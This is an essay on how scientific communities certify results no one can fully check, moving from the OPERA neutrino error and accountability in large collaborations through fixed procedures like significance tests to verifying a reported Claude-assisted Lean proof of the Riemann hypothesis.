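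A fault of that kind misled the physicists of OPERA, an experiment under a mountain at Gran Sasso in Italy. They timed neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, over the 730 kilometres from CERN. In September 2011 they announced that the neutrinos were arriving about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have. The uncertainty was only about 10 nanoseconds, and the data included more than 15,000 neutrinos. The result, if correct, would have conflicted with Einstein's theory of relativity.

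The team had worked blind, using outdated calibration figures until the analysis was finished so that nobody could steer it towards an expected answer. They also said that they could not explain the result and asked other physicists to examine it. About 15 members, including Luca Stanco of Italy's National Institute for Nuclear Physics, still kept their names off the first paper because they thought it was too early to publish, although they had not found the error.

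That autumn CERN sent much shorter pulses of neutrinos, which ruled out one suspected mistake. The neutrinos still seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds early, and Stanco signed the new version. But the second measurement had used the same clock as the first. In December, members checking the timing equipment found that an optical fibre carrying the time signal to OPERA's main clock was not fully screwed in. This delayed the signal by about 73 nanoseconds, so the clock ran late and the neutrinos seemed early. A second fault, in an oscillator, had partly offset this error.

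Other experiments in the same laboratory confirmed the explanation. Physicists compared the arrival times of cosmic-ray particles that passed through both OPERA and a neighbouring detector called LVD, and found that OPERA's clock had been wrong from mid-2008 until December 2011. Another neighbouring experiment, ICARUS, timed neutrinos from the same beam and found no sign that they were faster than light. OPERA's spokesperson and its physics coordinator resigned in March 2012.

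Blind analysis failed here because it protects against wishful thinking, which was not the problem. The second measurement failed because it used the same faulty part. Separate detectors helped catch the error, as did people who understood the equipment well enough to trace the fault to one connector.

### Who knows the mass of the Higgs boson?

If none of the 5,154 authors can follow the whole argument, it is unclear who knows its conclusion. Hardwig offered two answers and left readers to choose. Either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence or perhaps even fully understanding the claim, or the community knows it and its members may say only "we know". In a footnote he mentioned a third option, that nobody knows, but found it unattractive because it would mean that much of science isn't knowledge.

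Knorr Cetina's fieldwork supports treating the community as the knower. The philosopher Alexander Bird agrees. He thinks science as a whole knows a result when it is available for scientists to use, much as a person knows something she can recall when she needs it. This can explain how science still knows a measurement that stays in the literature after its authors have retired. It is less helpful when members disagree. In September 2011 most of OPERA's members put their names to a result and about 15 did not, so it would be odd to say the group had a single opinion about it.

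The alternative is a network of individuals. According to Koskinen, the philosopher Ronald Giere thought that people and machines could share the work of producing knowledge, as with the Hubble space telescope, but that only the people were responsible for it. Giere argued that we can usually tell who is doing their job badly and which piece of equipment is faulty. In *Pritchard's reply to commentaries on 'Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge'*, Duncan Pritchard distinguishes "socially extended" knowledge, which an individual has partly through colleagues' abilities, from "distributed" knowledge, which belongs to the group itself. One of his commentators, Mirko Farina, used software engineering to argue that even closely integrated teams often have only the socially extended kind.

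Eric Winsberg, Bryce Huebner and Rebecca Kukla worry more about who can answer for a result than about who knows it. In *Accountability and Values in Radically Collaborative Research* (2014), they point out that researchers make many small judgements that no method settles. For example, a doctor in a drug trial may have to decide whether a patient's fainting fit counts as a side effect. Counting too many such events may make a good drug look dangerous, and counting too few may make a dangerous one look safe, so the right balance depends partly on which mistake would be worse. When hundreds of people at dozens of sites make these judgements, no author can list them all, let alone defend them, and combining the authors' partial accounts won't produce a defence of the whole.

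This is a serious problem for drug trials, where the sponsor may profit from one kind of mistake. It is less serious in particle physics, because physicists agree on many of the thresholds beforehand. By convention, they claim a discovery only when chance alone would produce a signal that strong less than once in about three million tries.

A result can be certified before philosophers agree on who knows it, provided that someone can answer for each part of the work and someone is responsible for having checked that those people deserve to be believed. Ratti (2018), in *Epistemic Trust*, argues that senior co-authors who blindly trusted a dishonest colleague are responsible for the consequences, even if they are not legally guilty of misconduct.

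### What carries over to AI systems

Koskinen thinks AI breaks this arrangement. She starts from what she calls the necessary trust view, that scientists who can't check one another's work have to trust one another. She means trust rather than mere reliance, so the trusted party must be someone who can answer for the work.

Scientists have always used instruments they don't understand. Koskinen says this was acceptable because somebody else understood each instrument and could answer for it, just as people who cross a bridge trust its engineers. But some AI systems are opaque to everyone, including their developers. Her example is a small, brightly coloured patch that researchers designed to confuse image classifiers. When they placed it in a scene, the classifiers output "toaster" whatever else was there, and the reason was not entirely clear. A scientist would notice if a classifier labelled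 a seagull a toaster, but might miss a subtler mistake. Koskinen concludes that scientists can only rely on such systems, and do so blindly.

Her premise is open to question, since Machery (2025) argues in *Science Without Trust* that scientists don't need to trust even one another. In his sense, trusting a colleague means assuming that she has good reasons for what she reports, whereas relying on her means assuming only that she can have good reasons and is trying to. A baseball manager relies on his best hitters in this way, although they fail more often than they succeed. But Machery admits that someone who merely relies on a report believes only that it might be true. That may justify trying out an idea, but it doesn't justify certifying a finding. His kind of reliance also assumes that the source is trying to get things right, and it is far from clear what that would mean for an image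 classifier.

In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) accepts that science needs trust but thinks that Koskinen asks too much of the people who take responsibility. Parents are responsible for what their three-year-old does even though they don't understand the child's brain. In the same way, he argues, developers can take responsibility for a system if they can design, monitor and control it so that it works reliably. He adds that Koskinen's standard would let companies disclaim responsibility for any product they had made too complicated to understand.

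He also argues that scientists' own minds are opaque. A radiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to deposits on a scan and cite her training and her record, but she can't be sure that these led her to the diagnosis. Koskinen answers that this doesn't matter, because scientists justify a claim with reasons that others can examine, however they first came to believe it. Peters (2024) replies in *Living with Uncertainty* that software can supply similar reasons for an opaque system's output. Some programs highlight the parts of an image that seem to have influenced a classifier, and researchers can test the explanation by covering those parts and seeing whether the classifier does worse.

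Besides reliability, Peters wants specialists to have validated the system, scientists to have helped design it, developers to keep monitoring it, and its explanations to be reasonably faithful to how it works. Koskinen had read him as saying that reliability was enough.

Ortmann's *Of Opaque Oracles* (2025) comes closer to saying that reliability is enough. He argues that scientists don't need to trust an opaque system if researchers they can trust have tested it properly for the purpose at hand. His example is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It went through such a test in 2020 at CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. Many of its predictions were about as accurate as the laboratories' own results. Dari Zakharova goes further and uses Bird's account to argue that AlphaFold2's predictions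 can be scientific knowledge even though no individual understands the principles behind them.

Ortmann seems right about what scientists may believe. Hardwig said the chain must end with someone who has the evidence, and here it ends with the people who ran the tests. Their evidence is about the system rather than a particular protein, but the same is true of anyone who calibrates a sensor at CERN. Ortmann's answer also keeps the most important part of Koskinen's view, since scientists still have to trust the testers. *Foundation models for research* (2025) similarly reserves trust for people and their organisations, to keep it clear who is responsible.

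But Ortmann's answer applies only to the kinds of question on which people have tested the system, and it doesn't cover what to do when the system fails. OPERA's physicists could find the loose fibre, explain the 73 nanoseconds, work out which years of data it had spoiled and correct them. Researchers who find a mistake in an opaque system's output may learn only that it made one. The explanation programs that Peters describes can narrow the search for the cause, but he admits that none is foolproof. Asking the same model again, like OPERA's second measurement, can expose an accidental error but not a built-in fault.

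Koskinen was writing mainly about classifiers and simulations, whose output usually comes without an argument. A language model of 2026 can write out a derivation that people can examine without knowing anything about the model. Where specialists can follow the derivation, it meets Koskinen's demand for public reasons, and the model's opacity matters no more than a human author's. The number theorist's proof is public, but it is too long for her to read.

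A laboratory that uses results it can't examine in this way can still record which version of which system produced each result, and keep the inputs. If someone later finds a fault, the laboratory can then at least work out which results to test again.

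## Replacing expert judgement with fixed procedures

The physicists at CERN depended on one another's judgement, but they also limited it with blind analysis and a fixed threshold for claiming a discovery. Historians use the term mechanical objectivity for trust in procedures that leave little room for personal judgement. If no expert can follow an AI system's reasoning, a fixed procedure for checking its result is an obvious alternative to an expert's opinion. Experts have accepted fixed procedures in place of their own judgement before, sometimes willingly and sometimes under pressure.

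### Pictures that nobody had touched up

The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison (1992), in *The Image of Objectivity*, traced the idea through scientific atlases, the books of pictures from which anatomists, botanists and others learn what a specimen should look like. In 1747 Bernhard Albinus, professor of anatomy at Leiden, published an atlas that included the human skeleton. He cleaned and propped up a skeleton, then checked the position of its bones against a thin man who stood naked beside it. An artist drew the bones square by square through two grids.

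Where the skeleton was less perfect than he wished, Albinus "mended" it in the drawing, as a portrait painter might leave out a blemish. He did not think he was falsifying anything, because he wanted to show the best pattern of a human skeleton, which no single skeleton matched. He believed that long experience qualified him to recognise this pattern.

By the later nineteenth century many atlas makers regarded such corrections as a temptation, because an expert may alter a picture to favour his own theory. *Scientific Forms of Sight* (Galison, 2014) describes the German physiologist Otto Funke, who drew crystals exactly as they appeared under his microscope, including a yellow tinge that he knew came from the lens. In 1927 the pathologist Erwin Christeller left torn edges of tissue in his published plates to show that he had not tidied them. He admitted that drawings were better than photographs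 in many ways but thought photographs were far better proof.

It was reasonable to worry about scientists correcting their own pictures. When Camillo Golgi and Santiago Ramón y Cajal shared a Nobel Prize in 1906, Golgi used the ceremony to show pictures he called "semi-schematic", which fitted his belief that the brain was one connected net. Cajal, who thought it consisted of separate cells, was furious. Later research supported Cajal, so Golgi's corrections had made his pictures less accurate.

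Pictures made by machines still required judgement. Around 1900, an X-ray operator who moved the tube or the plate could exaggerate a deformity or make the outline of a bone disappear. Surgeons feared that juries in malpractice cases would take X-rays as plain fact. One doctor wanted sworn witnesses to say where the equipment had stood, and the American Surgical Association advised its members to learn to read the images themselves. Atlas makers who refused to pick a typical specimen printed many examples and left readers to work out what was normal.

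In the twentieth century, some scientists openly brought back judgement, in a form Galison calls trained judgement. Two radiologists who published an atlas of the skull in the 1960s argued that a dangerous lesion could be invisible against its background in an unaltered X-ray, so an expert had to make it visible. Astronomers who mapped the sun's magnetic field removed distortions their instruments had introduced. Unlike Albinus, these experts wanted to show a particular skull or sun accurately, and they claimed authority based on their training and practice.

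This history is better evidence of what scientists admired than of which pictures were most accurate. But it does show that a procedure can move judgement without removing it. With X-rays, the judgement moved to the person who placed the tube and the person who read the plate.

### The actuaries who kept their discretion

The historian Theodore Porter was more interested in experts distrusted by outsiders than in those who, like the atlas makers, distrusted themselves. His *Trust in Numbers* (1995) argues that experts adopt rigid rules mainly when powerful outsiders refuse to take their word, while professions that outsiders trust can go on using their judgement. Simple formulas often predicted better than clinicians did, yet doctors kept their discretion over diagnosis for a long time. On Porter's account, accuracy alone does not explain when experts give way to rules.

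One of his cases concerns actuaries, who estimate how much money an insurer needs to pay its future claims. A life insurer collects premiums for decades before it pays many of the claims, so it can look rich even when it won't be able to pay them. According to *History of Actuarial Profession* in the Encyclopedia of Actuarial Science (2004), none of the 47 companies that provisionally registered to sell life insurance in Britain in 1845 still existed in 1887.

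In 1853 a committee of Parliament looked into the problem. One solution was for the state to prescribe how every company must calculate what it owed, but experienced actuaries from reputable companies opposed this. They warned that uniform rules might produce "uniform errors", according to testimony that Surfing Complexity's *Book review* (2024) takes from Porter. For example, if an official table overstated how long people live, every insurer that followed it would set aside too little money, and no company would have a different figure to reveal the mistake. This was a real difficulty, since *Irritating Accounts of Insurable Lives* describes disputes in those years over whether general mortality tables suited particular insurers' business.

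The actuaries also doubted that the state could find the right person to apply the rules. Charles Ansell had told an earlier committee that the post of government actuary might go to a brilliant mathematician fresh from university who knew nothing about insurance. Samuel Ingall told the 1853 committee that the best security for the accuracy of a company's financial reports was "the character of the parties giving them", and William Farr assured its members that "actuaries are gentlemen".

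The actuaries largely won. When Parliament legislated in 1870, it required insurers to publish their accounts and the assumptions behind their valuations but did not prescribe the assumptions. Actuaries could therefore still fit their methods to each company, and their institute continued to examine new entrants. *Professional Negligence and Liability* reproduces a later ruling in which a judge defended this discretion. He said that statistics could more or less validate a mortality table, but that competent actuaries might differ widely over other assumptions.

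In return, they gave up an easy way to prove themselves to strangers. A customer who could not assess an actuary's character had little else to judge by, and a dishonest company could make the same claims about its gentlemen as an honest one. The arrangement depended on a small profession whose members knew one another. As the profession grew and its work became more complex, actuaries in several countries wrote formal codes and standards. In Britain, the Equitable, a mutual insurer founded in 1762, had to stop taking new customers in 2000 because it could not afford the promises it had made to existing ones. Five years later, the *Morris Review of the Actuarial Profession* called for more effective scrutiny of actuaries' advice.

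### The engineers who had to show their sums

The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, levees and harbours, was less successful at protecting its discretion. Early in the twentieth century, other officials usually accepted its figures on its authority alone, according to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a chapter of Porter's book. The congressmen who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and rarely examined its calculations closely.

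A 1936 law allowed the Corps to build a flood-control project only if the expected benefits exceeded the costs. The National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) quotes Porter calling the law a heroic effort by Congress "to control its own bad habits". But the law left the Corps to decide what counted as a benefit, and Porter (1996) says in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* that it changed nothing abruptly. The Corps's methods changed more because of its enemies than because of the law.

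Electricity companies objected to public dams that generated power, and railways objected to canals that would take their freight. Both sent representatives to congressional hearings, where they made the Corps explain how it had sampled its data, forecast its traffic and chosen its interest rates. These details could determine whether a project went ahead. Suppose a dam costs $100 million and brings benefits worth $5 million a year for 50 years. Those benefits are worth about $129 million today at an interest rate of 3%, but only about $79 million at 6%, so the dam is worth building only at the lower rate. The opponents rarely won, but they made it hard for the Corps to rely on its judgement alone.

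A quarrel between two federal agencies did still more damage. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive gave the job to the Corps if the dam would bring more benefit through flood control, and to the Bureau if it would bring more through irrigation. The agencies measured benefits differently and reached contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps and President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau. The fight lasted more than a decade and convinced officials that the agencies needed a common method.

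The Corps won the dam and kept building others. Its calculations gave it some protection against companies that accused it of favouritism, and grounds to refuse congressmen's worst ideas. But it had to give up much of its independence. Academic economists increasingly took part in the calculations, and engineers' judgement about a river counted for less unless someone could express it in dollars. The Corner House's *Cost-Benefit Analysis* observes that engineers in France and the UK were better insulated from such challenges, which fits Porter's view that the Corps came to rely on calculation because it was exposed to rivals.

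Porter's explanation fits the CERN physicists less well, because their science is prestigious and no hostile Congress forced a discovery threshold on them. But Porter also compares weak disciplines to "societies of strangers", in which informal ways of settling differences work badly. Such informal methods also work badly in a collaboration of several thousand people, even a prestigious one.

### A threshold that researchers learned to pass

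Medicine and psychology adopted a rule like the Corps's ratio. A researcher compares, say, patients who took a drug with patients who took a dummy pill, and calculates how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug did nothing. If the answer is below 5%, the result is called "statistically significant".

Porter argues that regulators needed a fixed rule like the significance test because drug companies could dismiss an official's judgement as arbitrary. In psychology, early users of significance tests included telepathy researchers, whom hardly anyone believed, and educational psychologists, who sorted hundreds of thousands of schoolchildren by testing them. The American Psychological Association's publication manual once told authors to treat a significance test "like an income tax return", taking what was due to them and no more.

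The rule became very influential in drug approval. In 1962 the US Congress required companies to show through well-controlled studies that their drugs worked, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually expected two successful trials. This is a demanding test if a company runs only two trials. A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better than a placebo in one trial, and about a 1 in 1,600 chance in both. But if the company runs ten trials and shows the FDA only the best two, the chance rises to about 1 in 40. The protection therefore depends on the FDA knowing about all ten trials.

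Readers of medical journals often did not know when a trial had failed to show that a drug worked. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), by the psychiatrist and former FDA reviewer Erick Turner and his colleagues, compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with what journals had published. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and researchers had published all but one of those. Of the other 36, they had left 22 unpublished and reported 11 as though the drug had worked. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, though the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive.

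Researchers could also pass the test within a single study without inventing any data. Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated this in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011). Their imaginary researcher could choose between two outcome measures, add participants if the first result was not significant, decide whether to take gender into account, and drop one of three experimental conditions. Each choice is easy to defend on its own. Someone who used all four would find a significant effect in 61% of studies where no effect existed. The psychologists also took similar liberties in a real experiment, and reached the impossible conclusion that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" had made students almost a year and a half younger.

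Even an honest researcher can pass a significance test without finding anything useful. In a trial with 10,000 patients in each group, a drug that lowers blood pressure by half a millimetre of mercury would probably produce a significant result, although no patient would benefit noticeably.

The usual remedy is to add a rule that researchers must register their main outcome before the trial starts. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, when registration became common, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Other things also changed, including the quality of the ordinary care that new treatments had to beat, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Porter describes a similar contest over taxes, in which accountants find loopholes, officials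 write more rules to close them, and the accountants look for loopholes in the new rules.

### Choices for whoever writes the rules

These cases suggest that one thing to settle before relying on a procedure is who writes it. On the Kings River, the agencies competing for the dam had written the methods that would decide who built it. Outsiders are less biased, but they may lack the practical knowledge that Ansell was concerned about. A sensible compromise is for practitioners to draft the rules and for their rivals to criticise the draft before anyone knows which side it will favour.

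It also matters who can inspect the procedure and its inputs. FDA reviewers and journal readers saw antidepressant trials analysed under much the same statistical rules, but only the FDA could count the trials that had failed.

Every procedure leaves something out, and the omission can be deadly. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often came before sudden death. The drugs did suppress them. But when researchers counted deaths in a large trial, 63 of the 755 patients on two of these drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo. The doctors had acted in good faith, but they had judged the drugs by their effect on heartbeats when they should have measured survival.

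People are more tempted to game a fixed procedure when a small difference in a number has a large effect on their career or income. A researcher whose p-value comes out at 5.1%, just above the usual 5% cutoff, has a strong reason to try one more analysis. Journals can weaken that incentive by agreeing to publish a study based on its design, before anyone has seen the result.

Finally, someone has to decide when to set the procedure aside. In Edge's *Epistemic Virtues*, Galison describes how physicists handled this when they searched photographs of particle tracks. Scanners studied atlases of familiar events and sent anything unusual to senior physicists, who judged whether it was a discovery. This arrangement leaves cases that the rules did not anticipate to expert judgement. It works only if the scanners can recognise an unfamiliar case and the senior physicists record why they made an exception.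 Without that record, people may use exceptions to get round the rule.

### A proof checker and a language model

A proof checker is a procedure in Porter's sense. Mathematicians or AI systems write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program tests whether each step follows by fixed rules. Anyone can read the rules and run the check again. A sceptic can also write a separate checker and compare the results. If the number theorist's unreadable proof were in this form, the government office's own staff could rerun the check, and they would not have to rely on her character or the AI company's. People would still have to judge whether the formal statement meant what the office thought it meant.

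A language model is also a computer program, but it is not a procedure of this kind. No public rule specifies what it should conclude about a new theorem or a chemical reaction, so nobody can check its answer against such a rule. Someone with a copy of the model and control over its random settings may be able to reproduce an answer exactly, but that only confirms what the model's answer is. Companies publish guidelines for their models' behaviour, but these are much too general to settle such questions.

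In this respect a model is more like the radiologist than the camera, because it learned its skill from a huge number of examples and nobody can write that skill down as a list of steps. The danger is that people will treat its answers as mechanical because a machine produced them, as the surgeons feared juries would treat X-rays.

Someone could reply that a published test record would serve the same purpose as a public rule. Doctors prescribe drugs whose action nobody fully understands, because the drugs' trials followed public rules. A scientific community could likewise agree on a set of questions, a marking scheme and a pass mark for AI systems, and publish the results. Ortmann's argument for relying on AlphaFold2 depends on a test of this sort.

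This reply is largely right about whether to use a model at all. A public test is much better than a company's assurance because rivals can attack it, as the railways attacked the Corps's figures. But a test record gives only a success rate, without the verdict on each proof that a checker provides. If a model is wrong 1% of the time and produces 700 proofs, about seven will be wrong, and the record does not show which. The rate itself may also be less certain than it appears, because a model with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of answering 300 test questions without a mistake.

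Tests of AI systems can also go wrong in the ways that drug trials do. A company can try ten versions of a model and publish only the best score. The people who set the test may write faulty reference answers, as the Yale physicists found, so the procedure still depends on specialists' judgement. Unlike a proof checker, a test can also become less reliable once it is public. Anyone can inspect published questions, but developers can train the next model on them. If the questions stay secret, outsiders have to trust the testers. Testers can avoid some of these problems by using new questions each time and publishing them afterwards, but then nobody can fairly rerun the old test on a newer model.

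How much these weaknesses matter depends on how people will use the answers. A chemist screening thousands of compounds can plan around a known error rate, because she expects some failures and will find many of them in the laboratory. But a government office whose cipher depends on a single theorem needs to know whether that theorem is true.

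## Certifying proofs too long for anyone to read

Mathematicians have relied on computers in major proofs for fifty years. At first, the computers did part of the proving, and nobody had a good way to check their work.

### Maps and oranges

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two countries sharing a border have the same colour. They showed that every map contains at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then confirmed, for each arrangement, that any map containing it can be coloured this way if all smaller maps can. The computation took more than 1,000 hours, and nobody could repeat it by hand. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, points out that the strategy was still human, since people had reduced the problem to a finite list of cases.

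In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, that is, read it through and see that it works. To believe the proof of the four-color theorem, they had to trust an experiment with a machine. He imagined mathematicians on Mars who admire a genius named Simon. Simon begins to leave out proofs that are too long for the others and assures them that he has checked the steps himself. They accept his results, and "Simon says" becomes a recognised way to justify a theorem. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, even if people have better evidence that the computer is reliable. The number theorist who tells the office that an AI system is usually right is making the same kind of appeal.

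Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveying is how people check whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. This seems right, but people then need another way to check proofs that are too long to survey.

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the usual pile of oranges on a market stall. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of 12 referees, who reported after about four years that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all of the computer calculations. They had not found a serious error, but an editor told Hales that they had run out of energy.

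The journal published the proof in 2005. Hales meanwhile led a project to write out every step in formal languages that software could check, and his team finished in 2014. Georges Gonthier had done the same for the four-colour theorem by 2005. Yang-Hui He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, calls such efforts heroic, but recalls that most working mathematicians saw them as "somebody else's business".

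### A proof in 17 million lines

Certifying proofs too long for anyone to read became a public concern on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. If he was right, there is a firm limit on how far the number of primes below a given point can differ from the number predicted. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) notes that a standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and is off by only 38,262. The hypothesis guarantees that such errors stay small even for numbers too large for anyone to count the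 primes below them.

Alpöge released a four-page note and the proof itself in Lean instead of an ordinary paper, because he thought it would be inappropriate to post "some massive unreadable travesty of 'slop'". The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 modules. Someone who read one line every ten seconds, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need 24 years to finish it.

Many outlets gave the length as more than 250,000 pages. This figure comes from a footnote in Alpöge's note, where he wrote that he had "amused" himself by trying to produce a written version. He later apologised for what he called a joke, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The figure is plausible as a measure of bulk, since the Lean code would fill about that many pages at 70 lines a page. But nobody has published a document of that length,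 and others have confirmed only the number of lines.

Lean reduces a proof to small steps, each of which applies a rule or an earlier result. Suppose the library already contains a proof that the square of any even number is even. To conclude that 36 is even, Claude could supply that theorem, the number 6 and a proof that 6 is even. Lean's kernel would check that the supplied proof establishes what the theorem requires. If Claude supplied 7 instead, it would have to prove that 7 is even, and the kernel would reject any attempt.

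Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe a design in which a small trusted kernel checks untrusted proofs. How Claude found a step and how often Claude is wrong make no difference to the check. People can read the checker instead of the proof. According to MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*, the core of one checker, written in the programming language Rust, has just over 1,000 lines, or over 5,000 with the modules it imports.

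### Checking the steps

The process starts with compiling the code, when Lean translates the files into proof steps and passes them to the kernel. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains that a proof should come as a complete project that fixes the exact versions of Lean and its libraries, because the outcome depends on them. Mathlib is the only direct dependency of Alpöge's project. Dozens of people rebuilt it within a day and found no errors, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

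Lean code can compile without proving anything. A list of problems in Lean from the American Institute of Mathematics includes the Riemann hypothesis as a single line, with the word "sorry" where the proof should be. Lean accepts "sorry" as a placeholder and only prints a warning. Lean files can also contain programs that run during compilation, so a dishonest author might be able to make Lean falsely report success.

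To guard against this, verifiers replay the proof. A separate program feeds the compiled steps to the kernel again without running the author's files. According to unwire.hk, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland published a log of his checks and found that all 175,187 modules passed. Verifiers also used an inert export, which records the definitions and steps but contains no programs to run, according to Mint (2026). Some complete replays were still running on 22 November, according to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, a day after the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified the proof.

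They could reasonably go ahead because they did not depend on a single kernel. Other people have written their own checkers for Lean proofs, and Sutherland ran several. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that nanoda, written in Rust, accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. A third checker, lean4lean, initially accepted all but five modules. Those five had reached a limit on the number of computing steps, and they passed once Sutherland raised it.

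A bug in one of these programs is unlikely to be present in another, as Hindustan Times points out. But they all apply the same logical rules, so a flaw in the rules could cause them all to make the same error. Con-leche and another checker, con-ron, address part of this worry because they come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Those guarantees still assume, among other things, that the computer works properly.

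Verifiers then list the axioms, the statements that a proof takes for granted. Lean has a command for this, and it would expose a hidden "sorry". Most of Mathlib rests on three standard axioms, which let mathematicians treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, pick an element from any nonempty collection, and treat related objects as equal when they choose to ignore the difference. Alpöge's five main theorems use only these three.

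A theorem's axiom list may not show everything the theorem assumes. *On the number of elite primes* (2026) contains 110 theorems that depend only on the standard axioms, but some of them need results that Mathlib lacks, including two consequences of a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. The paper openly states these results as hypotheses, so the theorems that use them have the form "if these results hold, then so does this one". The hypotheses are part of the theorem's statement and do not appear in the axiom list, so someone has to read the statement to find them.

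### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. The usual way to express this is that for every number n there is a larger number p such that p and p + 2 are both prime. Here is an attempt in Lean:

```
theorem twin_primes :
    ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n → (Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)) :=
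  fun n => ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)⟩
```

The second line is the statement and the third is a complete proof. The proof is valid, but it has nothing to do with twin primes. The arrow means "if … then", so the statement requires only a number p that begins a pair of twin primes if p is larger than n. The number 0 is never larger than n, so it satisfies this condition without being prime. The author should have written "and" (∧) instead of the arrow. Every checker would accept this proof, and its list of axioms would contain nothing unusual.

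*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives a similar example from calculus. The extreme value theorem implies that a continuous function on a closed interval has a highest point, a single x where the function is at least as large as it is at every y. Swapping "there is an x" and "for every y" leaves a statement that requires only that each y have some x where the function is at least as large, which anyone can prove by choosing x equal to y. The paper also describes a version that omits the condition that the set of points is nonempty. That version is false, so nobody could prove it and people would soon notice the mistake. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous because it can be proved, and other people may then build on it.

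This kind of mistake has already happened with the Riemann hypothesis. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, a reviewer discusses a file containing a theorem named RH. The theorem was mathematically trivial and applied only to functions with a symmetry that the zeta function lacks. For example, the zeta function is zero at −2, so the symmetry would require it to be zero at 3, but its value there is about 1.202.

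Alpöge's proof passed this test more convincingly than most could. Two comparison tools confirmed that his theorem matched Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described that formal statement more than a year earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so nobody had written that statement to suit Claude's proof.

The definition still had to be correct. It requires that every zero of the zeta function have real part 1/2, unless the zero is at 1 or a negative even integer. The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean must return something for every input, so Mathlib assigns a value there. The exception for 1 prevents that arbitrary choice from affecting the hypothesis.

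A reader also has to check that Mathlib's zeta function is the one Riemann studied. Mathlib contains a proof that it equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever the real part of s is greater than 1, and another that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard result in complex analysis, only one function fits both descriptions. Sutherland also tested whether the new theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This is a good way to look for mistakes in a definition, since a faulty one would probably make some of those proofs fail.

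Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs have unnoticed bugs. This is nearly true of the 17 million lines of steps, but it leaves out the few lines that people had to read.

### Who can do the checking

Compiling the code, replaying it and listing the axioms require a powerful computer and some familiarity with Lean, but almost no number theory, so dozens of people could rebuild the proof in a day. Far fewer could write a new checker, and everyone else has to trust that they wrote it well.

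The number of people who can judge whether a formal statement is faithful depends on the theorem, and nobody has counted them. The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state and uses mathematics that many students learn, so probably thousands of people could read the formal version after some practice with Lean. A theorem in a narrow specialty may involve dozens of definitions that only a small group understands, and few of them may read Lean. AI systems can help by translating the formal statement back into English or by looking for trivial solutions. But if the system that wrote the statement also explains it, it may repeat the same error.

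Apparently no one could follow the whole proof in late 2026. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medal winner, noted that no human yet fully understood it, International Business Times Australia reports. Alpöge himself has said it uses methods outside his specialty. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said he did not understand it yet either, but was inclined to accept it because the computer is "way pickier than I am", according to Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*.

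Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, argue that when the theorem was certified, the mathematical community could publicly explain its grounds for accepting it but could not yet explain why the argument works. Most mathematicians will still take the Lean and Mathlib communities' word for it, much as the Martians took Simon's. But while Simon's colleagues could only ask him again, anyone who doubts these communities can download the files and run a different checker.

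With a Lean proof, the number theorist could also contribute expertise of her own by reading the formal statement and telling the office whether it covers the cipher.

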